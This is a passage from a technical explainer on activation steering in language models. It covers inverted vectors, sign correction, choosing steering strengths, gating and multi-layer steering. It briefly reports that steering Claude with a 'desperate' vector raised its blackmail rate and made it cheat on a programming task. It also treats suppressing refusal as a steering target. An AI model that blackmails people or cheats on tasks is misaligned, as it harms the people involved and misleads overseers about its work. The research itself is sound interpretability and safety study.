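A simple linear example shows how this can happen. Let $c$ be 1 if a text expresses a concept and 0 if it doesn't. Head A outputs $a = c$ along its steering vector, and head B outputs $b = 3c$. A later component adds B's output to the concept score and subtracts twice what it reads from A:

$y = b - 2a$.

On unsteered text, $y = 3c - 2c = c$, so A's output and the final score are both higher when the concept is present. Steering A with strength $\alpha$ changes only $a$, which gives

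$y = 3c - 2(c + \alpha) = c - 2\alpha$.

| Text | Steering of head A | Output of head A | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept absent | +1 | 1 | −2 |
| Concept absent | −1 | −1 | +2 |

With a strength of 1, head A's output is exactly what it would be if the concept were present, but the final score falls to −2. In ordinary text, B rises together with A and adds more to the score than A subtracts, whereas steering raises only A. The score is linear in $\alpha$ with a negative slope, so the response is monotonic, as in the experiments.

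Real models contain components that subtract what earlier ones added, as with the neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other. Partial cancellation would only weaken a steering effect, and reversing it would require later components to subtract more than the head contributes.

The example also suggests why inversion is rarer in layer outputs. If both heads come before the injection, the difference of means for the whole layer includes the changes in both A and B. Adding it once raises $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 3, so the score rises by $3 - 2 = 1$, as it does in ordinary text. Real layers aren't linear, so there can be exceptions.

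### The inner-product response

Torop and colleagues looked for signs of inversion in the heads that come after the steered one. Let $\mu$ be a later head's own difference-of-means vector, $r_0(q)$ its output at the last token of question $q$ without steering, and $r_\alpha(q)$ its output when an earlier head is steered with strength $\alpha$. The inner-product response is

$\kappa_\alpha = \dfrac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[(r_\alpha(q) - r_0(q)) \cdot \mu\big]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(r_0(q) \cdot \mu\big)}}$.

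The numerator is the average change steering causes in the projection of the later head's output onto that head's own concept vector. The denominator is the standard deviation of that projection, which measures how much it normally varies between questions. If the standard deviation is 2 and steering lowers the projection by 1 on average, $\kappa_\alpha = -0.5$. A negative value at positive $\alpha$ means the later head responds as if the concept had become less present.

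They then take the slope of $\kappa_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ for each later head that detects the concept well, and average the slopes. They call this average the spoof score because steering a head imitates the presence of the concept at that head. The score indicates whether later heads register the concept as present or absent.

In the linear example, we can treat $y$ as the reading of a later head. If half of the texts express the concept, the reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 without steering. Steering changes the reading by $-2\alpha$, so $\kappa_\alpha = -4\alpha$ and the slope is −4.

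Among the 90 selected vectors, inverted vectors usually had negative spoof scores and regular ones had positive scores. The sign of the score alone classified 82% of the vectors correctly, and the score ranked regular vectors above inverted ones with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC rose to 0.99 for the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects.

These measurements were taken on the question, before the model had written anything, so the reversal is already present inside the model and isn't a product of the generated text. But Torop and colleagues describe the response as a diagnostic correlate of the reversal, not its cause. The later heads might take part in the reversal, or they might only reflect a change that happens elsewhere.

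### Correcting the sign

Inverted vectors are a problem for methods that steer many heads at once. Inference-Time Intervention, an influential method from 2023, picks the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign. If some of those heads have inverted vectors, steering them counteracts the effect of steering the others.

The proposed correction flips the sign for every head with a negative spoof score. Torop and colleagues compared it with the original method on written answers, promoting and suppressing five concepts in three models. They chose the number of heads and the strength separately for each method, and allowed at most 5% of answers to be degraded. The correction did better in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

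For refusal in Gemma, they also tried leaving the inverted heads out. A judge model scored refusal from 1 to 4.

| Heads with a negative spoof score | Score when promoting refusal | Score when suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Steered like the others | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Left out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Steered with the opposite sign | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Without steering, the score was 2.45, so the original method had almost no effect. Removing the opposing heads helped, and flipping them helped more. This is evidence that the flipped heads influence refusal in the direction opposite to the one expected from their vectors. It also addresses the concern that the vectors in the multiple-choice tests, which came from answer letters, might have picked up a bias towards a letter.

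All three failures were in Qwen. When the aim was to suppress refusal, the original method lowered the score from 2.66 to 2.21, but the corrected version raised it to 2.72. Averaging the spoof score over a larger set of later heads brought the result down to 2.44, which was still worse than the original method. The spoof score sometimes has the wrong sign, and flipping a head that already worked makes the steering worse.

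Finding the right signs by generating answers for 128 heads at 21 strengths would take an estimated 127 hours on one graphics processor, plus about $166 for the judge model. Using the spoof scores instead takes 2.6 hours and requires no judge.

The same scores also improved a method that stretches and shifts activations instead of adding a constant vector. With the signs corrected, it did better in both directions for all three combinations of model and concept tested. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers sparse-autoencoder features at several layers, also reports that features pointing against the steering direction weaken the intended signal.

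Flipping the sign of a steering vector can correct its direction but still leave it disrupting the text. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that contrastive activation addition inverts when input features correlate with the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. Flipping the sign left a component in the vector that disrupted the text whether the experimenter added or subtracted it.

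### Whether a direction reverses between layers

There is little evidence that the same direction promotes a concept at one layer and suppresses it at another.

The closest example is Kendiukhov's (2026) study of Geneformer, a transformer that reads gene activity in a cell instead of words, in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*. Kendiukhov chose 14 sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in mature cells, amplified each one fivefold in immature cells, and measured whether the model's output moved towards maturity.

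| Layer | Features tested | Share of cells moved towards maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8% to 54% |
| 5 | 2 | 43% and 91% |
| 11 | 4 | 0% to 44% |
| 17 | 3 | 100% for each |

All 14 features indicate maturity, yet steering with most of those at layers 0 and 11 pushed cells away from it. These may be further cases of detectors that suppress what they detect. Each layer had different features, so the results don't show that a single direction changes sign between layers. The average shifts were also tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 in cosine similarity, and only three features represent the last layer.

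In language models, steering at a deeper layer usually weakens the effect instead of reversing it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered Llama 3 8B between agreeing and disagreeing with users. The effect was largest at layer 8 of 32 and negligible at layer 24. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steering towards refusal and steering away from it worked best at almost the same depth, about 40% of the way through the model. The best layers for the two directions were two apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and identical in the 70B model.

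In Zhao's experiment, later layers didn't reverse the persona vector after a single injection. Zhao measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the change in the activations at several depths. It fell from 0.62 at the injection layer to 0.18 at the last layer when Zhao added the vector, and went from −0.49 to −0.07 when Zhao subtracted it, keeping its sign throughout. The nearly perpendicular shifts that Sinii and colleagues found in later layers weren't reversals either.

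In Gemma, attention heads in layers 20 to 23 produced both inverted and regular vectors, so two heads at about the same depth can need opposite signs. This suggests that depth doesn't determine the sign. If a sweep uses a different head at each layer, a reversal caused by the choice of head could be mistaken for an effect of depth.

A direct test would inject one fixed vector at every layer, at the same small relative norm, and measure the slope of the effect near zero strength. None of these studies did this. Even if the slope clearly changed sign between layers, the result would need careful interpretation, because the same direction can represent different things at different layers.

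## How to find a working range of strengths

Getting the sign right still leaves the choice of strength. Making that choice takes two curves from the same sweep, one for the intended effect, $E(\alpha)$, and one for quality, $Q(\alpha)$. The working range is the set of strengths that reach a minimum on both:

$\{\alpha : E(\alpha) \ge e \ \text{and}\ Q(\alpha) \ge q\}$.

The range depends on the experimenter's choice of $e$ and $q$, as well as on the model and the vector. Here is an invented sweep of six strengths for the wedding vector, each given as a fraction of the residual norm. Effect is the share of answers that mention weddings, and quality is the share that are readable and answer the question.

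| Strength | Effect | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 30% |

Suppose an effect below 30% is too weak to be useful. The range then depends on the quality threshold.

| Minimum quality | Working range | Strength with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | – |
| 90% | 0.2 only | 0.2 |
| 90% of the unsteered value (88.2%) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
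| 70% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two middle thresholds differ by less than two percentage points, but one allows a best effect of 35% and the other 65%. Researchers with identical measurements could therefore reach different conclusions about how well this vector works if they used different thresholds.

### A search procedure

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength $\alpha^\star$ at which the text visibly degenerates, and then searching below it. With a quality budget added, the procedure has four steps:

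1. Start with a small addition, such as 0.02 of the residual norm, and keep doubling it until the text loops or stops making sense. This gives $\alpha^\star$.
2. Measure effect and quality at about ten strengths between zero and $\alpha^\star$, with more of them where either curve changes quickly.
3. Discard every strength whose quality is below the threshold, and keep the one with the largest effect.
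4. Measure both again on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

Step 2 needs a grid because the effect can rise and fall as strength increases. A search that compares two strengths and moves towards the better one could stop at a minor peak. Quality usually falls steadily, so repeatedly halving the interval is a reasonable way to find the quality limit.

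It also makes sense to stay a little below that limit. At small strengths, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength, while the effect grows roughly in proportion to it, so reducing the strength by 20% avoids 36% of the increase in cross-entropy and loses only about 20% of the effect.

Herbster and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their experiments on honesty and compassion. They chose the layer, strength and steered positions that gave the highest trait score while keeping judged coherence to at least 90% of the unsteered model's under a benign system prompt. But they fixed the range of strengths in advance. For honesty in Qwen3.6 27B, all three of their methods did best at the largest strength tested, with coherence still well above the limit, so a wider range might have included better settings.

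### Two estimates of the range

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), Louapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct constantly bring up the Eiffel Tower, much as Anthropic had done with Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge. The steering vector was a sparse-autoencoder feature of length 1, added at layer 15 of 32. At each strength, a judge model scored 50 answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned the tower, how well they followed the instruction, and how fluent they were.

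| Raw coefficient | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Almost no change |
| 5 to 10 | The tower appears, while fluency and instruction-following drop abruptly |
| Above 10 | Mentions of the tower decline and the text turns into "E E E E" |

The best coefficient was 8.5, about half the length of a typical activation at that layer. Louapre found it with the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. With the ordinary mean, no steering would have scored best, because the unsteered model's ratings of about 0, 2 and 2 average 1.33, while the ratings at 8.5 were about 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0, which average 1.08.

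No single coefficient worked for every prompt. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. In response to a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

On a larger set of 400 prompts, the average harmonic mean at strength 8.5 was 0.44, compared with 1.67 when a system prompt told the model to mention the tower. The harmonic mean of three such ratings is either zero or at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one rating. The optimum is also imprecise, because by Louapre's formula for statistical significance, 50 answers per strength are too few to distinguish two strengths whose scores differ by less than about 0.4 standard deviations.

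*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, compares the working range across sizes of Gemma 3. The author asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon) and steered with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. The author then plotted the share of answers containing "owl" and the loss of accuracy on five simple Python tasks against steering strength. The range of strengths that produced the wrong answer without damaging coding narrowed as the models got larger. The largest models became incoherent before they said "owl".

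Part of the difficulty may come from the vector, which contrasts two wrong answers. It raises "owl" relative to "hawk", but not necessarily relative to the correct answer, "falcon". For two other questions, about geography and planets, the vectors used the correct answer as the contrast, and the range still narrowed as models got larger across the three smaller models. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits, and that a specific false fact is an unusually hard target. One reader suggested that larger models may need better vectors than a plain difference.

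This experiment used only five coding tasks and one pair of words per vector, so I wouldn't generalize its results to all steering. In summarization experiments by Braun and colleagues, larger models withstood strong steering better than smaller ones.

Half the activation norm doesn't always transfer as a setting either. In bamdad's formality experiment, also on Llama 3.1 8B, the last usable strength was 0.197 of the residual norm, well under half of Louapre's optimum. In Claude, adding the "desperate" vector at 0.05 of the norm more than tripled the rate of blackmail. Measuring strength relative to the norm accounts for the length of the activations, but the working range also depends on how later layers respond to the direction, how many positions the experimenter steers and what counts as acceptable text.

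Raw coefficients transfer even less well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a study in which coefficients below 50 changed behaviour while preserving capabilities. That limit is nearly six times Louapre's optimum of 8.5. Anthropic's Golden Gate work used 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation, whereas Louapre's optimum is less than twice the highest activation of the Eiffel Tower feature. The best layer varies too. Herbster and colleagues got the best results about a third of the way through Llama 3.3 70B, at layers 26 and 29 of 80, and halfway through Qwen3.6 27B, at layer 32 of 64.

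### Varying the strength by token

A fixed coefficient adds the same amount to every token, even those that already express the concept. The simplest alternative is clamping, which sets a feature to a chosen level and so adds less when the feature is already active. In Louapre's experiment, clamping increased mentions of the tower without harming fluency, but an earlier benchmark on Gemma models found that clamping worked less well than adding a fixed amount.

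Herbster and colleagues developed two methods that first check where each activation lies along the steering vector. Let $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$ be that position, where $\hat{v}$ is the vector rescaled to length 1. A classifier trained on aligned and misaligned responses supplies a threshold $m$. Both methods leave a token alone if $\rho \ge m$. Otherwise they change its position as follows:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the token to a fixed target, $\mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+$, where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation for aligned responses.
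- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)$. At $\alpha = 1$, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the threshold.

In this invented example, the threshold is 0, the target is 3, the fixed method adds 3, and the mirror method uses $\alpha = 1$.

| Position before steering | After fixed addition | After target method | After mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
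| −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The experiments used much stronger settings. For honesty, the mirror method used $\alpha = 4$, which moves a token that was below the threshold to seven times that distance above it.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B under system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive. Herbster and colleagues measured accuracy on the MMLU exam separately, at the same steering settings.

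| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 94 | 82.2 | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The mirror method's advantage is preserving capabilities, but some of that advantage may come from gentler steering, since the method had a weaker effect on both traits here. In Qwen, the fixed coefficient did best for honesty, scoring 80, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method. It did worst for compassion, with 71 against the target method's 77 and the mirror method's 78. Neither new method measurably slowed generation.

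The target method failed on honesty in Llama because activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, were near or below the honesty threshold. The method classified many of these tokens as dishonest and moved their activations all the way to the target. The mirror method also changed these activations, but it moved those just below the threshold only slightly.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the threshold with a gradual gate. For a steering vector $v$, each steered layer computes

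$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}$.

The gate $g$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a token comes from text that needs steering. A token with a gate value of 0.9 gets 90% of the full strength. To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained a gate for each layer on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. If a gate can't distinguish the two kinds of text, its value stays near 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

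Every method had to stay within the same limits on quality loss, which makes the comparison fairer. Perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the lowest toxicity score that a difference-of-means vector reached within these limits.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed coefficient | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
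| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate also reduced toxicity when combined with two other steering methods. It helps because it steers neutral text only a little, so the experimenter can use a larger $\alpha$ before reaching the limit.

The budget covers only neutral text, where the gate is supposed to stay nearly closed. It doesn't limit the damage to steered text, and a toxicity classifier may well label nonsense as harmless. In a demonstration that steered away from bananas, the gated model continued a neutral story normally, but given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, it wrote "He lives in the file" and went on to write about file numbers.

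A classifier can also be confident about text unlike anything in its training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this with two separate factors. One weakens steering when the activation already matches the desired behaviour. The other reduces the strength the more the prompt differs from a set of familiar prompts, and switches steering off if the prompt is more unusual than all of them. The basin method of Finlayson and colleagues also sets a strength for each token, while rotation methods replace the strength with an angle.

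### Spreading the vector over several layers

Adding the same vector at ten layers puts ten times as much of it into the residual stream as adding it at one layer. A fair test of multi-layer steering therefore has to divide a fixed total strength among the layers.

Zhao steered Qwen3.5 0.8B with the concise-persona vector, splitting a strength of 0.7 across the layers from the midpoint on. The weights for these layers sum to 1. Compared with applying the full 0.7 at layer 12, this shortened answers by another 18.6 characters, roughly doubling the effect of single-layer steering. The final activations also aligned slightly better with the words describing the persona.

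Shorter answers are ambiguous evidence, because text also gets shorter when it breaks down. This was clear when Zhao varied the steering strength at a single layer.

| Raw coefficient, vector of length 1 | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 209 |
| 0.3 | 195 |
| 0.7 | 185 |
| 1.0 | 145 |
| 1.2 | 111 |
| 1.5 | 42 |

Zhao puts the usable range of strengths at about 0.3 to 1.0. Above that, answers became fragmentary or empty. The last layer's ranking of the persona's words kept improving up to a strength of 1.5, so this internal measure couldn't have revealed the limit. Spreading the vector across layers may have made the model more concise or moved it closer to breakdown. In a second model, Qwen3 0.6B, single-layer steering had no statistically significant effect on answer length.

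In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tested steering with a separate vector at every layer. They fine-tuned models to use analogies, bullet points or archaic language. They then computed the steering vectors as a linear approximation of how the new weights changed the activations. The table shows how often a classifier found the intended behaviour, averaged over the three behaviours and all their combinations.

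| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 35.4% |

In Mistral, steering at all layers reduced the use of analogies from 16.6% to 0.3%. The two conditions also used different fine-tuned weights, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of the drop. Kunda and colleagues kept their main comparison to one layer because other steering methods degrade the output when applied at too many layers.

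Louapre also found little benefit from steering at more layers. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers improved fluency a bit but slightly reduced mentions of the tower. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination of eight strengths. Each additional layer adds a strength to tune, and noisy ratings make tuning harder.

### Damage that readable text can hide

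In the honesty experiment on Llama, the fixed coefficient and the target method both met the coherence requirement but lowered MMLU scores by 13 and 16 percentage points. The coherence judge rated fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, and a wrong answer can score well on all four. An experimenter who only read the outputs would have considered these settings safe.

Steering can also change behaviour in ways the text doesn't reveal. For example, steering with the desperate vector made Claude cheat on a programming task without sounding desperate. Herbster and colleagues cite a safety benchmark on which steering one trait often changed others. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) that even moderate steering for traits unrelated to safety can change a model's safety behaviour.

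A quality budget should therefore include factual accuracy and some behaviours that the vector isn't meant to affect, measured both on prompts that need steering and on prompts that don't. The measures also need checking. Zhao compared keyword-based scores with a judge model's labels on 500 answers, found that they agreed little better than chance, and withdrew two conclusions as a result.

### What a steering study should report

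With the following details, a reader can check a claimed working range and compare it with others.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Units | The length of the added vector and the typical activation length at the steered positions, which together give the relative norm |
| Layer | The injection layer, the model's layer count and the token positions steered |
| Both signs | Results for adding and subtracting the vector, including strengths close to zero, where an inverted vector is easiest to recognize |
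| Full sweep | Every strength tested, including those that ruined the text, with the number of prompts and the variation between them |
| Random-direction control | Results for several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions |
| Quality | Scores at every strength, a threshold chosen before the sweep, and how unreadable answers count towards the effect |
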